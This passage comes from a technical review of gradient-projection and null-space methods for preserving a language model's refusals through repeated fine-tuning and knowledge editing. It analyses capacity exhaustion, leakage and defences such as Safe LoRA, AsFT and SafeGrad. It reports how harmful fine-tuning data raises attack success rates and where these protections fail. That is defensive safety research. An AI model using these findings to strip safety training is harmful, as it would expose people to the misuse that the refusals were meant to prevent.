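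A network that is full in every layer has no such option, and Saha and colleagues expect a fixed-size network to run out of capacity well before it has learned hundreds of dissimilar tasks. If each task has its own unconstrained output layer, a full network can still learn a new task by training a new classifier on its frozen features. A language model has a single output layer, so it cannot do this if the trainer protects that layer.

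### What a partly full layer costs

Learning slows long before a layer is full. Suppose that a gradient has length 1 and points in a random direction among n dimensions. Each of its components then has an average square of 1/n. Projection removes fn of those components, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_{\text{free}}\rVert^2 = 1 - f$$

At 78% occupancy, 22% of the squared length remains, or about 47% of the length (√0.22 ≈ 0.47). The 22% figure matters more for learning because it is also the share of first-order progress that a small step keeps.

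The constraint usually removes more of a real gradient than of a random one. Real gradients lie in the span of the new task's inputs, and in a trained network most inputs lie largely along the same few directions. Earlier tasks also used these directions most, so the method protected them first.

*BISECT* (Saliencro, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a new task uses the same directions as earlier tasks in a vision transformer, an image model built much like a language model. It ranked each layer's directions by how strongly earlier tasks had used them. The top 35% held more than 80% of the new task's activation energy, and the bottom 30% held 5.5%. If a trainer protected the top 70%, a random gradient would keep 30% of its squared length. A real gradient would keep about 5.5% of its squared length, or 23% of its length, if its energy is spread across directions in the same way as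 that of the activations.

They also prove an upper limit for LoRA adapters whose input-side matrix P is frozen and has orthonormal rows. If Q is the trainable output-side matrix, Y is the layer's output, and G is the sum of xxᵀ over the new inputs, then

$$\lVert\nabla_Q L\rVert_F \le \lVert\nabla_Y L\rVert_F\,\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(P G P^\top)}$$

The trace is the new task's energy in the directions P allows. When P allows only rarely used directions, the trace is small, and Q receives little gradient however large the errors are.

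It is less clear how much this lowers accuracy. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because standard classifiers get them wrong, InfLoRA reached 49.4% after ten tasks, compared with 53.0% for ordinary sequential LoRA, which protects nothing. When Saliencro and colleagues held the training procedure fixed and varied only the choice of directions, InfLoRA's choice reached 57.2%, and their own, which favors directions that the new task uses more than the old tasks did, reached 60.0%. So the restriction probably lowered accuracy by a few points, and something else about InfLoRA's training accounts for the rest of its poor result.

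A new task can also be blocked in a layer with few protected directions. *TRGP* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes two tasks with the same labels, where every input in the second is the negative of an input in the first. If the first task's weights are W, the second task needs −W, but its inputs span the subspace that the first task protected, so the projected gradient is zero. Similar tasks therefore use up the space more slowly than dissimilar ones, but they are more likely to need directions that are already protected.

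### Remedies and what each gives up

The simplest way to free up space is to lower the energy threshold. In the earlier example with singular values of 9, 3 and 1, lowering it from 0.95 to 0.85 would protect one direction instead of two. Inputs that use the dropped directions would then be less protected. On the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, Saha and colleagues found that lower thresholds increased forgetting and reduced average accuracy, so the extra space did not make up for the added forgetting.

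Another approach is to make each task use fewer directions. Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity and Heterogeneous Dropout for Continual Learning in the Null Space*, let only the k most active neurons in each layer pass on their signal. In practice, a small set of neurons then dominates each task, and the activations span fewer directions. To keep the next task from relying on the same neurons, they switch neurons off at random during training, and more often if earlier tasks used them heavily. Neuron j stays on with probability

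$$p_j = \exp\!\left(-\alpha\,\frac{b_j}{\max_i b_i}\right)$$

where b_j counts how often it has been among the top k and α sets the strength of the effect.

On 50 scrambled-digit tasks, Gradient Projection Memory alone finished with an average accuracy of 36.6%. Sparse activations raised it to 55.0%, and adding the dropout raised it to 61.1%. Without sparse activations, the dropout lowered accuracy from 36.6% to 28.3%. On five tasks built from CIFAR-100, however, sparsity alone reduced accuracy from 28.8% to 26.6%, and dropout alone did best, at 32.1%.

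Keeping tasks apart also prevents them from sharing useful features, and Abbasi and colleagues turned off the dropout for a sequence of closely related tasks. A more basic difficulty is that an existing chat model's activations are already dense. Making them sparse would mean retraining much of the model, which could itself damage the refusals.

Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, allow some learning in the protected directions. Each stored direction i gets an importance between 0 and 1,

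$$\lambda_i = \frac{(\alpha+1)\,\sigma_i}{\alpha\,\sigma_i + \sigma_{\max}}$$

and the trainer multiplies the gradient along that direction by 1 − λᵢ instead of removing it. With singular values of 9 and 3 and α = 1, the first direction has an importance of 1 and stays blocked. The second has an importance of 6/12, so half of the gradient along it gets through. A large α brings back full projection.

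Compared with full projection, the method raised accuracy from 72.5% to 76.1% on ten CIFAR-100 tasks and from 60.4% to 62.8% on miniImageNet, but forgetting rose from almost none to between 1 and 1.5 points. It also collected 12% more total reward than full projection on a sequence of six Atari games.

Scaling delays saturation but does not prevent it, because a direction's importance can only rise as more tasks use it. The delay can be long. After 20 tasks, 37% of the stored directions in the last layer before the classifier were fully blocked in one network, and 18% in another. For protecting refusals, scaling has the same weakness as an energy threshold. A direction that matters only for a rare kind of harmful request would have a low importance, so most of the gradient along it would get through.

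TRGP leaves the protected weights alone and learns a new way to read them. For each layer, it finds the old tasks whose subspaces contain the most of the new gradient. If B holds the protected directions of one such task, the new task uses the weights

$$W_{\text{eff}} = W + W B\,(Q - I)\,B^\top$$

where Q is a small trainable matrix. In the example with negated inputs, Q = −I solves the new task exactly, because W_eff then acts as −W on every input in the old subspace. Even a full layer can adapt in this way. Accuracy on the five dissimilar datasets rose from 91.2% to 93.6%.

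But each task needs its own matrices, and choosing the right ones requires identifying which task an input belongs to. Requests to a chat model arrive without task labels. With the matrices, Saha and Roy also measured up to 78% more training time than for Gradient Projection Memory, and up to about ten times the memory use.

*Beyond Not-Forgetting* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) introduced CUBER, a later method that does change the old weights, but only where the new task seems to help an old one. CUBER stores a loss gradient from each old task. In layers where the new gradient lies largely in the old subspace and points in a similar direction to the stored one, it permits the update but penalizes its size. The paper proves that the old loss does not rise if the steps are small enough and the gradients stay aligned throughout training.

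CUBER thus gives up the guarantee that old outputs stay the same for a chance to improve them. This is a bad tradeoff for refusals, because the stored loss gradient carries little information when the model already refuses with near certainty, and gradient conflict did not predict the damage in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

The trainer can also add parameters, either by widening layers, which gives them more input directions, or by adding modules with their own weights. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 groups of classes, four methods that enlarge the network reached between 50.8% and 56.8% accuracy with 1.3 to 2.7 times the original capacity, while Gradient Projection Memory reached 57.7% in the original network. Training a separate network for every task reached 61.0% with 20 times the capacity. Enlarging the network was therefore not worthwhile for 20 tasks of this kind, although it might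 be for a longer or more varied sequence.

A method can avoid accumulating protected directions by storing none. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* recomputes the weakest directions of the current weights before every task. After ten tasks, the type of layer with the fewest weak directions still had about 314 out of 768, more than twice the 128 that a task may use. The balance of strong and weak directions also stayed about the same over 50 tasks drawn from CIFAR-100. But the network may still use the weak directions to process old inputs, so having many of them doesn't guarantee that it can learn without interference.

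### Is space the limit in language models?

The occupancy figures above come from small image networks and do not carry over directly to language models, which have far wider layers but also far more varied training data. Researchers often avoid the full method at this scale. *Beyond Retention* (2026) calls the covariance matrices it attributes to Gradient Projection Memory computationally infeasible for large language models, and works with LoRA adapters instead. "Infeasible" seems too strong for storage alone, because the covariance matrix of a 4,096-wide input has as many entries as a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix. Keeping one for each such layer therefore takes about as much memory as another copy of those weights. *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the growing subspace, but for the gating modules that combine adapters.

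A model can also stop learning well while it still has room. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) trains language models on a sequence of tasks while keeping weight changes within a fixed bound, without using projection. By the sixth task, updates were saturating, although on average 40% of the original room remained. The paper concludes that the limit was the optimizer, which could not use the remaining room.

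A network that has trained on many tasks in a row can become worse at learning new ones even with no constraint on its updates, for example because some of its neurons have stopped responding to any input. This is called loss of plasticity. To help distinguish it from exhaustion, the trainer can turn projection off for one run on a copy of the model. If the copy learns the new task as well as a fresh model would, the constraint was the problem. If it still learns poorly, freeing directions will not help much.

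Some protected directions may do little to prevent forgetting. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) relates forgetting to the smallest angle between two tasks' gradient subspaces and finds that methods such as O-LoRA add little when the tasks are already close to orthogonal. If the same holds for full projection, protecting a dissimilar task brings the least benefit even though it uses the most directions.

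### The count for safety

Whether repeated fine-tuning fills the space with protected directions depends on what the trainer chooses to protect. Suppose, for illustration, that safety needs 400 directions in a layer of width 4,096. If the trainer records them once and protects nothing else, 90% of a random gradient's squared length survives in both the first run and the hundredth, because no run adds to the protected subspace.

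A company that trains one model on medical questions, then on its own code, then on legal documents will usually want to keep the earlier skills too. Suppose that each finished task adds 200 directions. The protected subspace at the start of run n then has 400 + 200(n − 1) directions, and the layer is full after 19 tasks. (A provider that fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model for each customer avoids this problem, since no copy has any earlier customer's task to protect.)

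The space can also fill up when the trainer protects only safety. Fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so the directions that matter for refusing may change too, and a careful trainer will want to re-estimate them after each run. If each new estimate adds 40 directions and the trainer keeps all the old ones, the layer is full after 93 runs. The table gives the share of a random gradient's squared length that remains after projection in each case.

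| Start of run | Safety, recorded once | Safety and every earlier task | Safety, re-estimated with nothing discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 11 | 90% | 41% | 80% |
| 20 | 90% | 0% | 72% |
| 51 | 90% | 0% | 41% |
| 94 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Real gradients would probably keep less than this in every column, for the reasons given earlier. But the middle column assumes that tasks never overlap. If they overlap at random, as the scrambled digits roughly did, each run uses up about 5% of the remaining free space, which never quite reaches zero. About 7% of the layer would still be free after 50 tasks.

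Methods that protect less of each task use up capacity more slowly. For example, a 4,096-wide layer has room for 256 mutually orthogonal rank-16 O-LoRA adapters, because each adapter reserves only 16 directions, however many the task's inputs span.

The first column depends heavily on how many directions must be protected for safety at the start. Harmful requests cover many subjects, languages and styles, and a high energy threshold over all of them could take up most of a layer. If 3,000 directions were protected instead of 400, only 27% of a random gradient's squared length would remain. The model would be hard to teach from the first run, though repeated fine-tuning would not make this worse.

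Re-estimating the protected directions doesn't have to fill the layer either, if the trainer discards old directions as new ones are added. *SafeAnchor* (2026) finds safety directions in LoRA adapters using Fisher information, which measures how much small weight changes affect a model's output probabilities, and updates these directions after each new domain. A method like this can keep the subspace at a fixed size by retaining only the strongest 400 directions after every update. But the next training run can then weaken any refusal that relied on a discarded direction.

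When a model runs out of unprotected directions, its layers can no longer change, so it stops learning but keeps its refusals. It can become less safe if the trainer then restores learning by lowering the threshold, scaling the projection or discarding old directions, because each of these allows changes that the original constraint ruled out.

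## What leaks through the constraint over long task sequences

Projection would preserve old behavior indefinitely if updates had no effect on any old input. In practice, each training run changes the old outputs slightly, and the next run starts from the changed model. How long the constraint protects old behavior depends on how large these changes are and whether they cancel or build up.

### Where the leaks come from

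The energy threshold produces the most predictable leak. Hu and Zhou, for instance, protect the directions that hold 99% of the old inputs' energy. Take a typical old input x of length 1 and call the part of it outside those directions x_free. Energy is squared length, so

$$\lVert x_{\text{free}}\rVert^2 = 0.01, \qquad \lVert x_{\text{free}}\rVert = \sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$$

Energy is squared length, so leaving out 1% of an input's energy leaves out a component with 10% of its length. A projected update has no effect on the protected part of the input, so ΔWx = ΔWx_free, and the output can change by up to a tenth as much as it could under an unconstrained update of the same size. Reducing this to a hundredth would require a threshold of 99.99%, which would use up the layer's free directions much faster. Even for linear regression, which has only one layer, Peng and colleagues say that Gradient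 Projection Memory and its relatives converge only approximately to a solution of all the tasks.

Orthogonal Gradient Descent, which stores gradients of the outputs instead of layer inputs, has a different leak. If the weights move by Δ, an output f changes by approximately

$$f(\theta+\Delta) - f(\theta) \approx \nabla f\cdot\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$$

where H describes how the gradient itself changes from place to place. Projection removes the first term. The second grows with the square of the distance, so moving twice as far roughly quadruples it. In the tests by Saha and colleagues on ten scrambled-digit tasks, Orthogonal Gradient Descent lost 6 percentage points on earlier tasks when the network made one pass over each dataset and 14 points when it made five. Gradient Projection Memory lost 3 points either way. This fits the theory but doesn't settle the matter, since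 plain replay also forgot more with the longer training (11 points instead of 5).

In a deep network, leaks also travel upward. Suppose that changes in the earlier layers have shifted a layer's old input from x to x + e. Its output then changes by

$$(W+\Delta W)(x+e) - Wx = We + \Delta W x + \Delta W e$$

The middle term is the layer's own leak. Even if that leak is zero, the other two terms remain, because the old weights pass on the shift e and the new update acts on it. The trainer built the protected subspace for x, so e can fall outside it. If each of 32 layers adds a change of 1% and passes on the change it receives at full strength, the final change is 32% when all the contributions point the same way and about 6% when their directions are unrelated.

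The optimizer can also cause leaks when the trainer projects only the gradient. As the Adam example showed, rescaling each weight separately can turn a projected gradient back toward an old input. Momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step, is harmless while the constraint stays the same, because a sum of projected gradients is also projected. It causes leaks when training switches to a new task, because the sum still contains directions that have just become protected. With the usual decay factor of 0.9, the leftover momentum moves the weights by a further 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 times its size at the switch as it decays.

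Weight decay changes the weights more slowly, but the change never reverses. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, every step shrinks the weights by one part in 100,000, or 1% over a run of 1,000 steps and almost 10% over ten such runs. The new task cannot undo the shrinkage in the protected directions, because projection blocks its gradient there. LoRA avoids this problem for the original weights because it freezes them.

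A trainer can eliminate all the leaks from the optimizer by clearing the momentum between tasks and projecting the final step, including weight decay. There is no similar fix for the leaks from the discarded directions or the shifted inputs.

### How small leaks add up

Let δ₁, δ₂, …, δ_T be the changes that T successive tasks cause in one old output. The squared length of their sum is

$$\Big\lVert\sum_{t}\delta_t\Big\rVert^2 = \sum_t\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2 + 2\sum_{s<t}\langle\delta_s,\delta_t\rangle$$

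If the changes are independent and have no preferred direction, the dot products average out to zero, and T leaks of size δ add up to about √T·δ. If they all point the same way, they add up to Tδ. In between, where c is the average cosine of the angle between two leaks, the total is

$$\delta\,\sqrt{T + c\,T(T-1)}$$

The table shows the total for leaks of 1% each, as a share of the original output's length.

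| Tasks | Independent (c = 0) | Slightly aligned (c = 0.1) | Fully aligned (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 4% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 33% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 318% | 1,000% |

Even a slight alignment eventually makes growth proportional to T. But after ten tasks, a slight alignment is almost impossible to tell from none (4% against 3%), and most continual learning tests run no longer than that. A method can therefore pass such a test comfortably and still fail after a hundred tasks.

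When people fine-tune chat models, the leaks from unrelated datasets may partly line up. The training examples share formatting tokens, and nearly all of them show a model doing what it was asked. These common features could push the weights in a common direction.

### Less forgetting, weaker learning

Projection's reputation rests on tests with image classifiers. Researchers usually report forgetting as backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between the moment the network learned them and the end of the sequence. A value of −0.14 means an average loss of 14 percentage points. In 2021, Saha and colleagues compared several methods with joint training, which uses all the tasks' data at once and gives a rough upper bound on accuracy. The last column of the table below is calculated from the two before it and shows the average accuracy on tasks just after the network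 learned them.

| Ten-task sequence | Method | Final accuracy | Backward transfer | Accuracy just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled digits | Orthogonal Gradient Descent | 82.6% | −0.14 | about 95% |
| Scrambled digits | Orthogonal Weights Modification | 90.7% | −0.01 | about 92% |
| Scrambled digits | Gradient Projection Memory | 93.9% | −0.03 | about 97% |
| Scrambled digits | Joint training | 96.7% | – | – |
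| CIFAR-100 | Orthogonal Weights Modification | 50.9% | −0.30 | about 78% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gradient Projection Memory | 72.5% | 0.00 | about 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Joint training | 79.6% | – | – |

Orthogonal Weights Modification barely forgot on the scrambled digits with a small, fully connected network, but it lost 30 points on the CIFAR-100 photographs with a convolutional network. A method's performance on one kind of network is evidently a poor guide to its performance on another.

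On CIFAR-100, Gradient Projection Memory forgot almost nothing but still finished 7 points below joint training, so it must have lost those points while learning. It reached only about 72% on each new task, whereas Orthogonal Weights Modification reached about 78%, close to the ceiling, and then lost much of it. The longer miniImageNet sequence of 20 tasks shows the same pattern. A-GEM reached about 69% on each new task but dropped to 57.2% by the end, while Gradient Projection Memory had no measurable forgetting and finished at 60.4%, compared with 69.5% for joint training.

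Some of this gap may come from differences in tuning, and joint training also benefits from seeing related classes together. But the main problem seems to have shifted from forgetting to weaker learning. That would be a good trade for refusals, if customers accept a model that learns their task less well.

### What task labels hide

The researchers told the network at test time which task's output layer to use, except on the scrambled digits. This makes the problem easier because later tasks can't overwrite an earlier task's output layer, and because, with ten classes per task, the network chooses among only ten answers even though it has learned a hundred.

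Saha and colleagues also ran a test without this help, in which the network learned the ten handwritten digits one at a time and then had to recognize any of them. Gradient Projection Memory reached 70.7% and lost 26 points on earlier digits. The best method in the comparison reached 81.8% by generating imitations of old examples and replaying them during training. An older method of the same kind reached 59.6%, less than Gradient Projection Memory. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights, scored 10%, the same as a network that always names the last digit it learned.

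Projection performs poorly here because the network is never trained on two digits in the same run. Preserving its old response to a 3 does not train it to distinguish a 3 from a 7 introduced four tasks later. Saha and colleagues concluded that some replay was probably unavoidable in this setting and suggested combining it with projection.

A chat model is closer to the test without labels, since its requests arrive unlabeled and it uses one output layer for all of them. If a company fine-tunes the model on chemistry questions, the model has to distinguish those from the dangerous chemistry questions it last saw during safety training. Near-zero forgetting with separate output layers is weak evidence that the model will make this distinction.

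### Language models over six and eight tasks

Hu and Zhou tested O-LoRA, which keeps adapters orthogonal on the output side, on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a language model that accepts images. Over a sequence of six tasks, the average loss on earlier tasks rose at every stage, though more slowly toward the end.

| After task | Ordinary LoRA | O-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 points | 1.3 points |
| 3 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
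| 4 | 13.6 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 15.3 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 18.8 | 14.0 |

O-LoRA thus prevented only about a quarter of the forgetting, which is not surprising for a penalty that does not protect old inputs. Its scores at the end of a sequence of eight tasks were very uneven. It scored 86.6% on the first task, a set of science questions, which was the best of any method compared. On the third, ImageNet classification, it scored 12.4%, while Hu and Zhou's own method scored 94.2%. O-LoRA's average of 56.7% does not show this spread, and a safety behavior that fared like the third task would be lost.

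Hu and Zhou's method projects on the input side, and they also tested the model without projection. Over the same eight tasks, the model without projection averaged 69.0% on each task just after learning it and 64.9% at the end of the sequence. With projection, the averages were 68.1% and 67.5%. Projection therefore reduced learning by about 1 point and prevented about 3.6 points of forgetting. Losses also hardly accumulated with projection. The model had lost 3.4 points on the first task after learning the second, and 4.6 points in total across the seven earlier tasks after learning the eighth.

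This is the most encouraging result for projection in a language model, but the projection covered only the small image-feature network, because the language model itself stayed frozen. Each task also had its own prompt generator, and a router chose among the generators by comparing the input with a stored summary of each task. Most of the protection came from keeping the tasks separate. Using the last generator for every task lowered the final average by almost 10 points, to 57.7%, while removing the projection lowered it by 2.6 points.

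### Thousands of edits

The longest sequences come from knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a model by calculating a weight update directly instead of training. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, brought null-space projection to this field. Their method treats certain layers as lookup tables, where an input vector called a key stands for a subject and a relation (say, the city where some event took place), and the layer's output stands for the answer. To estimate what must not change, they collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀. They then compute the eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ, which measure the energy along each direction, and let P project onto the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01. The update ΔP for a batch of new facts minimizes

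$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lVert\Delta P K_p\rVert^2 + \lVert\Delta P\rVert^2$$

The first term fits the new keys K₁ to the new answers V₁. The second protects the keys K_p of earlier edits, and the third keeps the update small.

After AlphaEdit made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, in batches of 100, the model preferred the new answer to the old one 98.9% of the time on CounterFact, a standard set of deliberately false facts. MEMIT, an earlier method without projection, scored 65.7%. AlphaEdit also kept the model's scores on six general language tests at their original level through 3,000 edits. But accuracy on neighboring facts that the researchers had not edited fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, which was already a sign of leakage.

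*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the original results and extended the test to 10,000 edits. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) also tested AlphaEdit to 10,000 edits, applying them one at a time. The table gives the share of AlphaEdit's CounterFact edits that succeeded in each test.

| Test | Model | Early score | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
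| Suresh and Hariharan | Llama-3-8B | 99.3% (2,000 edits) | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Suresh and Hariharan | Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% (2,000) | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Suresh and Hariharan | GPT2-XL | 99.5% (2,000) | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Suresh and Hariharan | GPT-J | 99.8% (2,000) | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 97.3% (300) | 0% | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 98.5% (300) | 0% | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-J | 98.9% (300) | 95.9% | 82.6% |

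The 49% and the 0% for Llama-3-8B probably reflect the same collapse. Suresh and Hariharan count an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, so a collapsed model still passes on about half of edits by chance. Liu and colleagues require the new answer to be the most probable of all, which almost never happens in a collapsed model.

GPT-J's rebound is harder to believe because accumulating damage should not repair itself. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the rebound is an artifact, and Liu and colleagues found no collapse at 5,000 edits. It is safer to conclude that AlphaEdit breaks most of these models between 2,000 and 5,000 edits and that GPT-J lasts longer. The breaking point also depends on the dataset. On ZsRE, a set of ordinary factual questions, 84.2% of Llama-3-8B's edits were still correct after 5,000 edits, but none were after 10,000.

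These edit counts don't translate directly into numbers of fine-tuning runs. An edit changes one fact, while a fine-tuning run may take hundreds of steps on thousands of examples. Llama-3-8B had collapsed by 5,000 edits whether they were made one at a time or in batches of 100, which required only 50 weight updates. This suggests that the amount of new material matters more than the number of updates.

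### Why the edited models collapsed

Liu and colleagues trace the collapse to the approximate null space. K₀K₀ᵀ usually has no eigenvalues of exactly zero, so AlphaEdit treats the small ones as zero, and each edit changes the old outputs a little. Over 2,000 edits, the accumulated change kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that a finite set of keys gives only an estimate of the null space.

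MEMIT also lasted longer than AlphaEdit once Liu and colleagues gave it the same protection for past edits. After 5,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B, MEMIT still had 87.1% of them right, while AlphaEdit had 0%. MEMIT has no projection, but it penalizes every change to the old outputs, so it always penalizes edits in directions just below AlphaEdit's cut-off. AlphaEdit applies no extra penalty there, however many edits use those directions.

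BetaEdit combines the two approaches by restoring the penalty on old outputs and recomputing the projector every 1,000 edits so that it also covers past edits. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, Llama-3-8B still got 73.2% of them right. It scored 57.4 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, compared with 10.0 for a collapsed model. When either the penalty or the recomputation was removed, the model collapsed within 5,000 edits.

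Liu and colleagues also supply evidence that updates that align with each other are dangerous. Editing methods normally attach a new fact to the subject's name, which differs from one edit to the next. When the researchers instead attached each fact to the last word of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", the keys overlapped heavily. After 300 edits to Llama-3-8B, the success rate was 54.7% instead of 96.8%, and after 2,000 it was zero instead of 95.6%, even with protection for past edits. Fine-tuning examples share far more than one token. The experiment tested the edits rather than the model's earlier refusals or skills, but the model's general-knowledge score also collapsed.

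These results may be weaker evidence about projection than they seem. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that AlphaEdit's default projector on Llama-3-8B was almost identical to the identity matrix, because only a few dozen of the layer's more than 14,000 directions had enough energy to exceed the cut-off. Switching the projector off barely changed the results across most of the range of settings they tried, but changing the strength of the penalty on the update's size determined whether editing collapsed or succeeded. A version with no projector and a uniform penalty averaged 87.7% across three measures of editing quality after 1,000 edits, the same as AlphaEdit.

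Fang and colleagues credited the projection for AlphaEdit's results. But AlphaEdit both adds the projector to MEMIT's formula and replaces the penalty on old outputs with one on the size of the update, so their headline comparison with MEMIT cannot separate the effects of the two changes. They also reported that adding the projection code to three other editing methods improved editing by 28% on average, which is hard to reconcile with the projector having almost no effect. For AlphaEdit itself, the direct test by Yang and colleagues seems more informative, at least up to 1,000 edits.

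AlphaEdit succeeded up to 3,000 edits and collapsed by 5,000, but these results are not good evidence either that projection works or that a stricter projection would fail. When Yang and colleagues tried stricter projections, lowering the cut-off to protect more directions, the model retained unrelated facts better but the edits succeeded much less often. Gradient Projection Memory showed the same trade-off on CIFAR-100, with less forgetting but weaker learning.

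Suresh and Hariharan also tracked refusals, using both the unsafe and the harmless requests in XSTest. Llama-3-8B's score for telling them apart held steady until about 5,000 edits, then fell sharply to the level of models that had scored poorly from the start. Its reading comprehension collapsed at about the same point, from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, so the refusals seem to have failed along with everything else. AlphaEdit had not specifically protected refusals, because the keys in K₀ came from facts in Wikipedia.

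## Whether safety has a subspace that can be protected

To protect refusals specifically, a trainer has to know which directions refusals depend on. Researchers have looked for these directions in the weights that safety training changed, in the gradients of a safety loss, and in the activations that harmful requests produce. The resulting methods all use projection or something close to it, but some keep the kind of update that others remove.

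### Directions from the difference between two models

Developers of open models often release both a pretrained (base) model and the chat model they built from it. The difference between the two sets of weights contains everything that the later training changed, including whatever produces refusals. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, use this difference as a guide. For each layer, they compute

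$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$$

After a LoRA run has finished, they replace the learned update ΔW with its projection onto the columns of V:

$$\Delta W \leftarrow \hat C\,\Delta W, \qquad \hat C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

The method projects the update only in the layers where projection would change the update's direction most, on the hypothesis that updates that stray from V are the ones that damage safety. It needs no safety data or extra training.

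For a square matrix, however, this formula should leave the update unchanged, because the inverse exists only if V is invertible, and then Ĉ = VV⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹Vᵀ = I. The matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2-7B are square. Yet they report that the formula reduced a harmfulness score from 4.66 to 1.18, on a scale of 1 to 5, so the matrix they computed cannot have been the identity. Rounding errors from inverting a nearly singular matrix are one possible explanation.

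The default formula, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F, is faster but is not in general a projector. A projector multiplies each of its directions by 0 or 1, while C multiplies the direction with singular value σᵢ by σᵢ²/‖V‖_F. If V is diagonal with entries 0.03 and 0.04, its norm is 0.05 and C has entries 0.018 and 0.032, so C shrinks every update to between 1.8% and 3.2% of its size. Making V 100 times larger would leave a true projector unchanged, but C would then have entries 1.8 and 3.2 and would enlarge every update.

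In general, the multipliers add up to ‖V‖_F. If that norm were 4 in a layer with 4,096 directions, the average multiplier would be about 0.001. Safe LoRA may therefore work largely by deleting the update in the layers it selects.

The results are consistent with C removing almost all of the update. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 3.0% to 95.8%. When Hsu and colleagues then applied C to every adapted layer, the rate returned to 3.0%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general chat quality, was 6.34, compared with 6.31 before fine-tuning.

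In a more realistic test, they trained the model on 1,000 dialogue summaries plus the 100 harmful examples and applied C in only seven layers. The attack success rate fell from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summary score fell only slightly, from 50.7% to 49.8%. With no harmful examples in the data, the attack success rate fell from 9.7% to 3.9%. So most of the damage seems to come from a few layers, which is useful whether or not V matters. Deleting the updates in those seven layers outright would be a good control.

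The largest improvement with harmless data was on Alpaca, where the attack success rate fell from 86.7% to 6.7%. But Hsu and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. GPT-4's harmfulness score for the unprotected model was only 2.25 out of 5, so many of those answers were probably not very harmful. Hsu and colleagues left out the comparison for Llama-3-8B-Instruct because it lost so little safety on Alpaca.

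Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, use the same difference during training instead of afterward. They split each update into a part along the alignment direction and a part orthogonal to it, and penalize the orthogonal part:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert (I - C_{\text{aligned}})\,\Delta W\rVert^2$$

AsFT was tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned for news classification with between 0% and 20% harmful examples in the data. On average, the attack success rate was 21.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.1% with AsFT, while accuracy rose slightly, from 83.3% to 83.8%. Safe LoRA averaged a 6.8% attack success rate and 81.0% accuracy. Nearly all of AsFT's benefit came from runs with harmful data. With no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 2.4%, and AsFT lowered it to 1.6%.

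Yang and colleagues justify AsFT's choice of direction partly by the average cosine between the alignment direction and a harmful update, which was 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for a random direction. They take this as evidence that harm lies in the orthogonal directions. But in both cases, over 99.99% of the update's squared length is orthogonal to the alignment direction, as it would be for almost any update in so large a space. If the alignment direction is a single vector, penalizing everything orthogonal to it is almost the same as penalizing the update's total size.

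This also explains why the attack success rate stayed high in AsFT's ablation, which instead penalized the part of the update along the alignment direction. That part was so small that restricting it could have had little effect. To show that the direction matters, AsFT would have to outperform a plain penalty on update size, ‖ΔW‖².

Yang and colleagues provide better evidence by moving the weights directly and measuring how far a model can go in a given direction before it becomes unsafe. Llama-2 could move 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along a harmful one, Qwen-2 44 times as far and Gemma-2 67 times as far. They call this a narrow safety basin. But they obtained the harmful direction by training on harmful data, so it was bound to be dangerous. Random directions are also nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction, and models stay safe for some distance along those.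 The danger therefore seems to lie in particular orthogonal directions, while AsFT penalizes all of them.

*CSULoRA* (2026) softens Safe LoRA's rule. It keeps the part of a finished adapter that matches the alignment difference and shrinks the rest, more strongly in the directions that match less.

### Directions from safety gradients

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, work with gradients and recompute the safety direction at every step. They compute one gradient on the customer's data, g_user, and another on a small set of harmful requests, g_align. If the two have a negative dot product, a step on the customer's data would raise the safety loss, so they remove the opposing part:

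$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{\langle g_{\text{user}}, g_{\text{align}}\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{align}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{align}}$$

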